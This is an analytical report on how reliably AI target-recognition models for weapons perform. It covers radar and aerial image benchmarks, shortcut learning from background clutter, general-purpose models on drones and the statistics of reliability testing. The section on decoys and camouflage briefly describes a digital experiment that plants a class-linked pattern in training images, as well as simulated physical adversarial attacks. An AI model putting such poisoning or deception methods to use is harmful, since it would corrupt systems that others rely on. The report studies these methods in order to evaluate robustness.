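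Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness varies by vehicle type, in almost the same pattern in the training and test images. Even flat grassland can return different echoes depending on, for example, the height and moisture of the plants. When the researchers rescaled the clutter so that the ratio no longer indicated the vehicle type, the clutter's share fell, but the larger networks still relied on its texture.

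These shares depend on what replaces a hidden region, and they don't measure how much accuracy would drop in a different field. Shaya cites a closer test, in which Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test images and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

Shaya also tested how much a network could learn without seeing the vehicle. He blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With only the central part of the image visible, it scored 98.5%. A network can therefore score highly on MSTAR using the vehicle alone, but it can also identify most vehicles from the surrounding ground, so the usual 99% score doesn't show which of the two it used.

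### What happened on a harder benchmark

The ATRNet-STAR dataset was meant to replace MSTAR. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology had a company fly a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle, in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The dataset therefore has about 97,000 different images.

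The team tested ten classification models, including networks of the kind that do well on MSTAR. The table compares their best result in each setting with the results of SARATR-X, a network the same laboratory had built and pretrained on radar images. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| What changed | Trained on | Tested on | Best of ten | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random 70% of images | Remaining 30% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
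| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Viewing direction | One 60° sector | The other 300° | 29.0% | 26.4% |
| Radar band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | One setting | Three others | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Changing the radar's band or polarisation reduced the best models' accuracy fairly little, while changing the place or viewpoint reduced it by more than half. The smaller training sets can't explain this difference, because the depression-angle and polarisation tests both used 24,361 training images, yet their best results were 43.1% and 84.6% respectively. The polarisation test is easier, though, because the same vehicle on the same spot can appear in both the training and test sets. The 96.4% from the random split is probably too high for a similar reason, since nearly identical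 views can end up in both sets.

Scores under familiar conditions did not reliably predict scores under new ones. ConvNeXt came second in the ordinary test with 96.0% but seventh in new scenes with 16.5%. The model with the lowest ordinary score, 76.4%, did best on images taken from new directions. Woodland, where echoes from trees can overlap the vehicles, was especially hard. The best model there scored 27.6%, and SARATR-X scored 2.7%. Models that also had to find the vehicle in the picture did little better in new scenes. Their best score, which also penalises missed vehicles and false detections, fell from 95.5% to 37.2%.

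Liu and colleagues suspected that the background was misleading the models in new scenes. Shaya's masking experiments support this only in part. His network's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on new ones. When everything outside a square around the vehicle was blanked out, accuracy on the new scenes was 30.8%, a gain of 8 points. But with the same masking, accuracy on the training scenes was 94.7%, so it still fell by 64 points. The background may explain some of this drop too, because the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two-thirds of the square was ground. The vehicle's own appearance also changes, such as when a building's shadow falls across it. Cropping the picture more tightly is an easy improvement, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

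### Gaps in the viewing angle

A small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly, according to the 2025 review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. To measure the effect on accuracy, Shaya trained networks on 230 images per vehicle type from the ATRNet-STAR dataset, varying only the depression angles of the images. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that angle. The US Air Force had a similar problem in a missile-recognition test.

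Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help. In tests at 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, and one trained at 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. One trained at 15° and 30° scored only 63.9%, because half of its images came from 15°, which is further from the test angle. More angles might help a developer who can collect more images at each, but Shaya did not test this.

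Shaya's last experiment is closer to a military situation, where an army may have pictures of most vehicles from the angle at which its drones fly, but pictures of a few types only from another angle. He trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and images of ten other types only at 15°. At 60°, it recognised the 30 types 69% of the time and the ten types 9% of the time. When no vehicle type had training images at 60°, the figure was 22%, so adding 60° images of the 30 types made the network worse at recognising the other ten.

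The network misidentified about 90% of the images of the ten missing types as one of the other 30. It seems to have learned to treat the appearance of a steep view as a sign of those 30 types. If the missing vehicle is a civilian lorry and the 30 are military, this error leads to a false engagement. Average accuracy over all vehicles would partly hide the error, because the network does well on most of them.

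### Training on simulated images

Measured radar images of an enemy's vehicles are hard to get, so developers would like to train on simulated ones. The SAMPLE dataset contains 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images of ten vehicles, and models trained on the simulated images reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones. But *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains that the pairs cover only 70° of the circle around each vehicle, and that the dataset's makers knew the real vehicles well enough to match their equipment and position almost exactly. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that accuracy dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable set-up.

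The same group took on a harder task in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model without any measured images, using ordinary 3D models of the MSTAR vehicles from the internet, one per type. They combined a simulator that looks for a fixed set of strong reflections with one that traces rays, hoping the simulators' errors would partly cancel out. The trained model recognised almost 88% of the measured MSTAR images.

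In the 2026 work, a model trained on 21,600 images from the ray-tracing simulator alone scored 86%. Radar waves also bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the researchers simulated each image with 30 different ground surfaces. They found that leaving this variety out of the training data could lower the score by more than 4 points. Training on all 648,000 images, 30 times as many, raised the score by about one point, to 87%.

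A model that scores 88% makes 12 errors per 100 images, compared with about one for a model trained on measured images. But the 88% may be better evidence that a model recognises vehicles, because the group randomised the clutter during training, so the model could not learn to identify vehicles by the patch of grass each had stood on in MSTAR. The test was still easy in other ways, since the researchers knew the radar's characteristics and trained the model at angles within a few degrees of the test angle.

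### Images from cameras

Darkness, cloud and the colour of the ground affect cameras much more than radar. Doubling a drone's altitude with the same lens halves a vehicle's length in the picture and leaves a quarter as many pixels to recognise it by. A lower viewing angle shows more of the vehicle's sides and less of its roof.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks to name the type of scene in aerial photographs, such as a stretch of coast. They trained the networks on the RESISC45 collection and tested them on two independent collections, AID and UC Merced, using only the labels the collections shared. Accuracy was 97–99% on RESISC45 images held back from training, 88–93% on AID and 84–91% on UC Merced. The largest fall, from 98.2% to 84.4%, made the error rate nearly nine times as high.

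Unlike on ATRNet-STAR, the network with the best ordinary score also did best on the new collections. Scores also fell much less, perhaps because telling a coast from a car park is easier than telling 40 vehicles apart. An important difference from target recognition is that the scene fills the whole photograph, whereas a vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels.

The collections also differ in several ways, including the places they cover and how the images were made. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate any single cause. To separate the effects of altitude, season, weather and concealment, a team would have to film the same vehicles again after each change. The ATRNet-STAR team did this with radar for scene and angle.

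### Decoys, camouflage and planted patterns

Researchers test ways of deceiving target-recognition models digitally, by altering the image file, or physically, by altering or covering the object itself and recording it again. A physical deception has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light, so a large effect in a digital experiment is only weak evidence that the same deception would work in the field.

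*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a purely digital experiment in which researchers added a faint background pattern to MSTAR images that varied with the type of vehicle. A model trained on these images scored 99.9% on test images with the pattern and 82.2% on the originals. With a much smaller alteration, the scores were 99.3% and 92.7%. An enemy would need access to the training data to make such changes. A developer who held back part of the altered collection for testing would have seen the 99.9% score but not the drop to 82.2%.

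*SAIPAS* (2025) studies attacks on radar recognition that are meant to work from any viewing angle. It simulates the physical attacks, which is closer to field conditions than altering finished images, but it does not test them with real objects.

Experimenters often imitate concealment by blanking out part of an image, but Liu and colleagues note that the real concealment in ATRNet-STAR looks different. Trees and buildings can add radar echoes as well as hide the vehicle. The woodland results are therefore evidence about real concealment, although nobody arranged the trees to deceive a model. MSTAR's ten vehicles and ATRNet-STAR's 40 don't include decoys, so a high score on either dataset is no evidence that a model can tell a tank from a dummy.

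### The tank classifier that learned the weather

Writers on AI often illustrate these problems with a story about an army that trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network correctly labelled every photograph held back from training, then failed on new ones. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

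No known experiment supports the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, compares versions going back to the early 1990s, which differ on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and which pictures were sunny. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend" in a 1992 article and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book that year without calling it a legend, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks*.

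The story most likely began with a question from an audience member. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks in photographs. He suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever confirmed this. The essay connects the talk with a project by Kanal and Randall in the early 1960s, which worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. Their method removed overall brightness, so if this was the project Fredkin heard about, his suggestion was probably wrong.

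The essay also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem, because developers now usually start with networks pretrained on varied photographs and can check which parts of a picture matter. In one such check, covering the sky didn't disturb a network's recognition of a tank, but covering the treads did. The argument is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but the radar results weaken it. Such pretraining reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance on clutter, but half of its score on MSTAR still came from clutter. The MSTAR experiments are a better warning than the legend because the data are public and other researchers have repeated the result.

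### How far dataset results carry over to combat

Armed forces have images that outsiders never see. A military model trained on a large, recent collection of them may do much better than the published models, but outsiders can't check. The results on public data are a good reason to ask a manufacturer for tests on new scenes and angles, but they don't give the error rate of its weapon.

Accuracy on these tests can understate or overstate how reliable a model would be in a weapon. ATRNet-STAR includes minicars from different makers, which a weapon does not need to tell apart. A model that identifies the right one of 40 types only a third of the time might still separate tanks from cars quite well. But the tests include only vehicle types the model has learned, and on a battlefield it will encounter many others. Every test image also contains a vehicle, so the accuracy figures don't measure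 false alarms on empty ground.

The vehicles in the ATRNet-STAR dataset were parked at set distances from one another, and no one was trying to hide them. The team flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. A fixed set of images can only measure performance against the concealment present when the images were recorded. Testers could imitate an enemy who adapts by running repeated rounds in which one team conceals vehicles and another retrains the model.

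## Specialised models compared with general-purpose models

A network trained on parked vehicles in two kinds of terrain has little relevant training for a third, so an obvious remedy is to train on much more data. Developers can broaden the training in several ways. They can train one recognition model on footage from every drone they fly instead of a separate model for each. They can adapt a network that somebody else has trained on millions of unrelated pictures so that it recognises vehicles. Or they can use a general-purpose model that also writes text and plans routes. People arguing about weapons often use evidence about one of these choices to draw conclusions about another.

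### Several small models or one large one

Ukraine's Avengers team builds software for the Ministry of Defence that finds military equipment in drone footage. In its experience, several small, specialised models can be much more accurate at this than one comprehensive model, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Each model handles one type of data, such as satellite images or footage from a particular drone. The team concentrates on the cases people find hardest, mainly small objects in poor-quality video.

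The claim is plausible. If a drone has one camera and usually flies in one band of altitude, vehicles appear at roughly the same size in all its footage, and a model for that drone doesn't also have to handle satellite images. But CSIS supports the claim with neither accuracy figures nor a controlled comparison. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same labelled footage with the same computing power, then score them on footage from new places. Without such a test, it remains possible that the comprehensive model did worse because it was too small for its job or had little footage from some of the drones. The software also assists analysts rather than steering weapons. The comparison is probably between two kinds of narrow model, since even the comprehensive one only has to find military equipment.

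With several models, someone has to choose which one to run. Suppose each small model is right 90% of the time on its own kind of footage and 50% of the time on any other, while the comprehensive model is right 85% of the time on everything. If the right small model is running with probability q, the accuracy of the set is 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), so the set beats the comprehensive model only when q is above 0.875. Choosing by camera is easy because the crew knows which camera is on the drone, but weather and terrain are harder to choose by because they can change during a flight. The Avengers team's first models were specialised. They learned from fixed roadside cameras and became less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the team had to analyse drone footage instead.

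The practical case for small models on board a weapon is stronger. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer them because they run quickly on small, inexpensive chips. A typical add-on module, with a chip, software and sometimes a camera, is smaller than a bar of soap. Speed matters because targets move. A model processing 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each frame, during which a car travelling at 54 km/h moves half a metre. If the model takes a full second, the car will be 15 metres past the position it gives.

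Small models are also quicker to retrain. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. A short delay and frequent updates can each make a weapon more reliable, but they are not evidence that a small model recognises an unfamiliar scene better than a large one would.

### What fine-tuning does to a pretrained network

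Many small models already benefit from broad training. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers use open-source computer-vision models to save time and money, and such models usually come pretrained on large collections of ordinary photographs. Pretraining enables a network to detect general features such as edges, textures and parts of objects. Engineers then add a final layer, called a head, that turns those features into the labels they need.

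Developers can adapt a pretrained network by linear probing, which trains only the head, or by full fine-tuning, which trains the whole network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on ten tests in which the new images differed from the training images. Both beat training from scratch, but fine-tuning did better than linear probing on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data. The table includes the paper's satellite test, in which networks learned to recognise 62 kinds of place, such as hospitals, from images of North America and were then tested on images of Africa and Europe.

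| Method | Familiar data, average | Unfamiliar data, average | North America | Africa and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 36.8% |

For example, suppose a is how much a vehicle looks like a tank from above, and b is how much it looks like one from the side. The correct score is 20a + 20b, and the pretrained network computes the feature 3a + 3b. Every training picture is taken from above, so b is always 0 during training. Linear probing leaves this feature unchanged and learns to multiply it by 20/3, which gives the correct score from either direction.

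Fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. If the multiplier starts at 0 and training proceeds in very small steps, the multiplier ends at 4 and the feature becomes 5a + 3b. The score from above is 4 × 5a = 20a, which is correct. The score from the side is 4 × 3b = 12b, which is 60% of the correct value. Training never changed the part of the feature that handles side views, because no training picture involved it, but the multiplier settled at a value that suits only the part that did change. Training the head first avoids the problem in this example, because the multiplier is already right when fine-tuning begins. This is the reason for the two-step method in the last row of the table.

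Linear probing's advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift in the data. In one test with everyday objects, where the new pictures closely resembled the old ones, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. Kumar and colleagues also found that the gap on unfamiliar data grows as the pretrained features improve, so better networks may not remove the problem. A unit that fine-tunes a detector on last month's footage risks raising the detector's score on held-back footage from the same month while lowering its performance in the next sector.

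### Newer models trained on images from above

Since 2025, researchers have run larger tests on "foundation models" for satellite and aerial images. These networks are pretrained on a broad range of such images, and developers adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops or finding vehicles. They are broader than a targeting model, but many can't produce a label until someone adds an output component, called a head.

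In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied 12 kinds of artificial damage, including haze, cloud and motion blur, to standard test images. The table shows how accurately some of the models they tested named the type of scene in an aerial photograph.

| Model | How it learned | Clean images | Average over damaged images | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | Filling in hidden parts of images, plus a head for the task | 84.6% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
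| GeoRSCLIP | Matching images with text, plus a head for the task | 97.4% | 91.8% | 71.0% |
| GeoRSCLIP | Matching images with text only | 66.1% | 60.4% | 44.2% |
| VHM | Language model that accepts images, with no training on this test | 80.6% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

On damaged images, VHM lost an average of 3.9 points of accuracy, the smallest drop of any model in the test, but it was still 15 points less accurate than the adapted GeoRSCLIP. A small drop is therefore a poor reason to choose a model that started out less accurate. The two GeoRSCLIP rows are the most useful for choosing between breadth and specialisation. Adding a task-specific head raised accuracy on damaged images by 31 points, while the loss from damage stayed just under 6 points. In this test, combining broad pretraining with specialised training gave the best results.

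The results are less encouraging for finding objects, where damage lowered the models' scores by more than 5 points on average and the kind of pretraining made little difference. Li and colleagues had no suitable open-source language models to include in this test, so VHM's robustness at naming scenes may not carry over to finding objects. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites a benchmark of 100 datasets, including satellite images, on which vision-language models did poorly at finding objects without extra training. These models also face their own form of distribution shift, and *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes a steady flow of reports of failures on unusual inputs.

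*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight networks pretrained on overhead images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. The researchers froze each network and trained only a head. Across four sets of scenes, the two groups had about the same accuracy on clean images. When the researchers simulated cloud and other disturbances, the overhead group was no more stable than the other group and was more overconfident. On the two sets where every network received the same colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 for both groups on clean images. Under heavy simulated cloud, it grew to 0.44 for the overhead group and 0.25 for the other. A gap of 0.44 could mean 80% confidence and 36% accuracy.

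Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule that lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is low would have withheld almost no answers. Standard corrections did not solve this. One roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also found that the models' ranking on clean images was a poor guide to their ranking under moderately severe disturbance, much as in the radar experiments.

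A model that is robust to one kind of image defect may not be robust to another. *RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) simulated specific defects in satellite images, taking most of the milder settings from the published specifications of real satellites. The models that coped best with a loss of resolution tended to cope worst with a change in overall brightness, and the same defect could hurt one model and help another. Combining defects lowered scores by up to 38 percentage points more than the worst of them alone. On one dataset, retraining the head on damaged images recovered about 75% of the loss from noise, but lower resolution still reduced the original score by about a fifth, because retraining cannot restore detail that the image no longer contains.

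All three studies changed finished images in software, and most of their tasks involve whole scenes or areas of land rather than single vehicles. They support starting from a broadly pretrained network, but not choosing one because its makers call it robust, without testing it against the particular changes the weapon will encounter.

### General-purpose models on drones

A drone pilot does more than recognise targets. A pilot may also notice that a tank has burned out, that civilians are walking towards it, or that the original order no longer makes sense. A detector trained to find tanks cannot use such information unless someone has built a separate function for it. The best argument for a general-purpose model is that it might be able to use this information without one.

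*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that general-purpose systems can't yet match human drone operators in capability or speed. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can make decisions that depend on context, but nobody has yet shown that they do so reliably in varied conditions, and they are too slow for many drone tasks.

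Memory is another obstacle to running large general-purpose models on weapons. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 200 gigabytes if each takes two bytes, or 50 gigabytes if engineers compress each to half a byte. A detector with 10 million parameters needs 20 megabytes at two bytes each. Larger, more capable models therefore need heavier, more expensive chips that use more power, which is a particular problem for small drones. Running the model on a computer elsewhere avoids the extra weight but depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

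GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on board most drones for at least one to three years, if current efficiency trends and hardware limits hold. The estimate does not cover whether such models would be fast or reliable enough to use. GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots for the foreseeable future, and to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions.

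General-purpose models are also harder to retrain. The leading American companies keep their models' parameters private, so drone developers can't fine-tune them on military data. They can fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, but according to GovAI the best of these are Chinese. A general-purpose model that developers can't update with last week's footage would lack one of the main advantages of the small models used in Ukraine.

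For now, large models mostly run outside the weapon itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* describes current US military AI as mostly narrow applications that help people process data, and says that drones still need a lot of help from pilots.

### Scout AI's demonstration

The American company Scout AI has tried to combine large and small models. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a closed test in California, drawing on reporting by WIRED. After someone entered a command into Scout AI's system, Fury Orchestrator, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and gave orders to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. The smaller models sent commands to the software that controlled the vehicle and drones. The vehicle went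 to its assigned position and launched the drones, one of which found an unarmed truck and blew it up without human intervention during the attack.

Even the smaller models are each about a thousand times the size of a 10-million-parameter detector. Scout AI uses a vision-language-action model, which, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, receives video and a written instruction and outputs commands for the machine. Engineers make such a model by fine-tuning a vision-language model on instructions matched with video and records of how the machine moved. The hazard that Kumar and colleagues described could therefore arise here too, though no published results show whether it does.

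Collin Otis, Scout AI's technical chief, argues for broad training by comparing models to soldiers, who get a general education before the army trains them. He told TechCrunch, in an interview relayed by OODAloop, that it is useful to start with something that already has a base level of intelligence. The comparison reasonably explains why broad training helps, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting model is dependable, and armies also test and supervise their recruits.

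Scout AI (2026) says that it ran the demonstration on real hardware, without scripted control or manual operation. This is evidence that the parts can work together. But the public accounts describe one successful attack on one test truck, and a system that works half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result on its first attempt. The accounts omit how many runs failed, if any, and the rate of false detections among civilian vehicles. The company expected to need at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who supports such experiments, warned that it is difficult to verify that these models behave reliably.

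A planning model also adds a stage that can fail. If it interprets 95% of orders correctly and changes nothing else, the 0.66 success rate in the earlier example falls to about 0.63, so the model is worth adding only if it improves another stage.

A general-purpose model might be useful for checking a small model's detections. Suppose a small model flags 9 of 10 tanks and 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles. If a general-purpose model reviewed each detection and rejected 90% of the civilian vehicles and 5% of the tanks, about 8.6 tanks and one civilian vehicle would remain. A second's delay for this review would often be acceptable before the weapon's final dive. But this assumes that the general-purpose model can recognise the small model's mistakes. If eight of the ten flagged civilian vehicles are harvesters that both models mistake for tanks, the review can remove no more than two.

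### Objections to frontier models in weapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026) that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic makes the Claude models and supplies them to the US military for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. Amodei did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He also called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital.

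Anthropic refused to let its models be used for such weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Amodei wrote that the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, replied that it would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. He wrote that it threatened to drop Anthropic from its systems, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards. He also wrote that the Department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

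As Amodei describes it, the Department's position concerns who decides how the military may use a model, and it neither contradicts nor concedes his claim about reliability. There are reasons to take that claim seriously, since Anthropic knows its own models well and was putting government business at risk. But the statement contains no error rates, no description of a test and no threshold for sufficient reliability.

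Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the dispute distracted people from a more basic problem. She argues that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting, even with human supervision, and that its accuracy is often around 50%. However, accuracy depends heavily on the task, so that figure can't replace a test on targets.

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, criticises generative models in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). She argues that they invent things, are poor at spatial reasoning and can't check whether they have completed a task correctly. They can also give different answers to the same input, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

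Some of her evidence is out of date, such as GPT-4's best score of 53% on spatial reasoning. GPT-4 is from 2023, and later models are far more capable. Her objection that answers vary is also weaker than it sounds, because engineers can remove most of the variation by always taking the model's most probable answer, and a fixed model can still consistently mistake a harvester for a tank. Her point about self-checking is harder to dismiss, because when a weapon acts alone, nobody else is there to notice its errors.

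An earlier paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025), called for a moratorium until researchers can model and predict these inventions. The GCSP paper rejects a general ban on AI in weapons, partly because the same technology has many civilian uses, and asks for rigorous testing instead.

### Why this does not vindicate narrow models

Even if frontier models are too unreliable to control weapons, that doesn't show that a small detector is reliable enough. Amodei's claim is about frontier systems. He praises the weapons in Ukraine for their value to defence, but gives no figures on how well they recognise targets. The two kinds of model also tend to fail in different ways. A general-purpose model may invent an object or misread an order, while a narrow one may detect the right shape but be unable to distinguish a wreck from a working vehicle.

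Cummings bases much of her case on self-driving cars, whose vision software is closer to a narrow targeting model than to a chatbot. In her analysis of 2023 crashes in California, half involved possible false detections, typically a car that braked suddenly and was hit from behind. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% involved missed objects and 7% were planning mistakes. These are shares of crashes, so they don't give an error rate per mile, and some of the sudden stops may have been for real hazards. Still, they do little to support the idea that conventional computer vision has solved the problem that generative AI has not.

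The most serious case she describes began when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by the company Cruise. The car detected her and braked, but still hit her. Its software then failed to detect her underneath, and the car drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Recognising pedestrians was one of the system's main jobs, and it had done so seconds earlier, but it had no way to infer that a person who had just disappeared from its cameras was still there.

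According to Cummings, developers of self-driving cars had anticipated only the two least common types of crash, and the others emerged after the cars went onto public roads. This weakens one of the best arguments for narrow models, that testers can list the conditions in advance and check each of them. These developers had a well-defined task and, by military standards, cooperative surroundings, but they still did not foresee the failures that caused five crashes in six.

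## How many tests it takes to show reliability

Even when testers have foreseen a condition, they need enough trials in it to distinguish reliability from luck. A weapon that works only half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three demonstrations in a row. The standard calculation gives the number of consecutive successes needed before luck becomes a poor explanation.

### The zero-failure rule

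Let R be the probability that a single trial succeeds. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is R^n. A weapon that is 90% reliable would get through 29 trials without a failure only 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, of the time, and a worse weapon would do so less often. Testers who see 29 successes and no failures can therefore say that they have shown a reliability of 90% at 95% confidence. In general, n successes show reliability R at confidence C when

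R^n ≤ 1 − C, which means n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Confidence describes the test: a weapon with a reliability of 90% or less has at most a 5% chance of passing this one. This doesn't mean that a weapon that passes has a 95% probability of being more than 90% reliable, because that probability would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand. Manufacturers call the rule the success run theorem, and Quality Digest lists it among the most common justifications for a sample size.

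| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, and allowing one failure increases the number of trials by more than half. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise found that one extra failure greatly increases the testing a self-driving car needs. Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they keep adding trials after each failure until the results meet the target, the stated confidence is too high.

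At 95% confidence, one successful demonstration shows only that reliability is above 5%. Eight hits in ten tests give an estimate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the weapon might miss more than half the time or hardly ever.

Even a weapon that is 95% reliable would usually fail a test meant to show 90% reliability, because it has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. A manufacturer who wants a good chance of passing needs a weapon well above the required reliability, or a longer test that allows some failures.

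The assumption most likely to fail in field trials is that the tests are independent. Suppose a team flies ten attacks a day for six days and all 60 succeed. If the flights are independent, the results show at least 95% reliability. If the weather decides whether a whole day's flights succeed or fail, the team has only six trials, which show at least 61%. Video has the same problem, since 3,000 frames of one truck are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

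### Sixty combinations of conditions

A weapon meant for five types of target, four kinds of terrain and three levels of visibility has 60 combinations to cover. Showing 95% reliability in each combination takes 59 straight successes, or 3,540 successful trials in all. A weapon that is 99% reliable in every combination has a 55% chance of 59 straight successes in any one of them, so on average it would fail the test in about 27 of the 60.

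Real lists of conditions are far longer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) names sun angle, wind, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and the enemy's actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. It recommends spreading trials across different conditions, because repeating trials under one set of conditions mostly measures the random variation within that set.

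However, spreading a fixed number of trials across more combinations leaves fewer for each one. The table shows what a team could claim after one successful trial in each of the 60 combinations.

| What the claim covers | Trials behind it | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 60 combinations | 60 | 95% |
| Average in fog | 20 | 86% |
| Average in woodland | 15 | 82% |
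| Average for one type of tank | 12 | 78% |
| That tank in woodland | 3 | 37% |
| That tank in woodland in fog | 1 | 5% |

All six claims come from the same perfect record. The 95% figure is an average that counts every combination equally, so it does not apply to a foggy month in a forest.

### Getting by with fewer trials

In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan, then fit a statistical model to all the results together. If p is the probability of success, a simple model is

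ln[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + target effect + terrain effect + visibility effect

This approach requires estimating ten numbers instead of 60: one baseline, four differences between targets, three between terrains and two between levels of visibility. Every flight in fog helps to estimate the effect of fog, whatever the target. This works only if fog changes the odds of success by the same factor for every target and terrain. Allowing a separate effect for each pair of conditions raises the count to 36, and the model would still not capture a problem that appears only with one truck, on snow, in fog. Learned recognition is prone to such problems because a network may rely on an unexpected combination of shape and background.

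Combinatorial testing instead looks for faults by making sure that the trials include particular combinations of conditions. In this example, 20 well-chosen trials can include every pair, such as every target on every terrain and every terrain at every level of visibility. They should reveal a weapon that always fails against trucks in snow, but could easily miss one that fails there a third of the time, since that pair may come up only once.

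Pooling treats results from different conditions, or from similar weapons, as evidence about one shared failure rate. A milder version lets the rates differ but assumes they come from a common distribution, so that good results in nine places raise expectations for the tenth. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this is reasonable for nearly identical systems in identical environments, but that such similarity is often hard to show for software. The radar experiments are a reason for caution, because models that scored 96% on familiar scenes recognised a third of the vehicles or fewer in new ones.

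Testers can also use what they knew before the trials. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible level of reliability and is updated after every result. Starting with all levels equally likely saves almost no tests, since showing 95% reliability then takes 58 successes instead of 59. A stronger prior can save many more. Suppose experts believe that a weapon is either 99% or 90% reliable. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 99% by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. Experts who begin 90% sure of the higher figure need eight successes to become 95% sure, while those who begin only 10% sure need 54.

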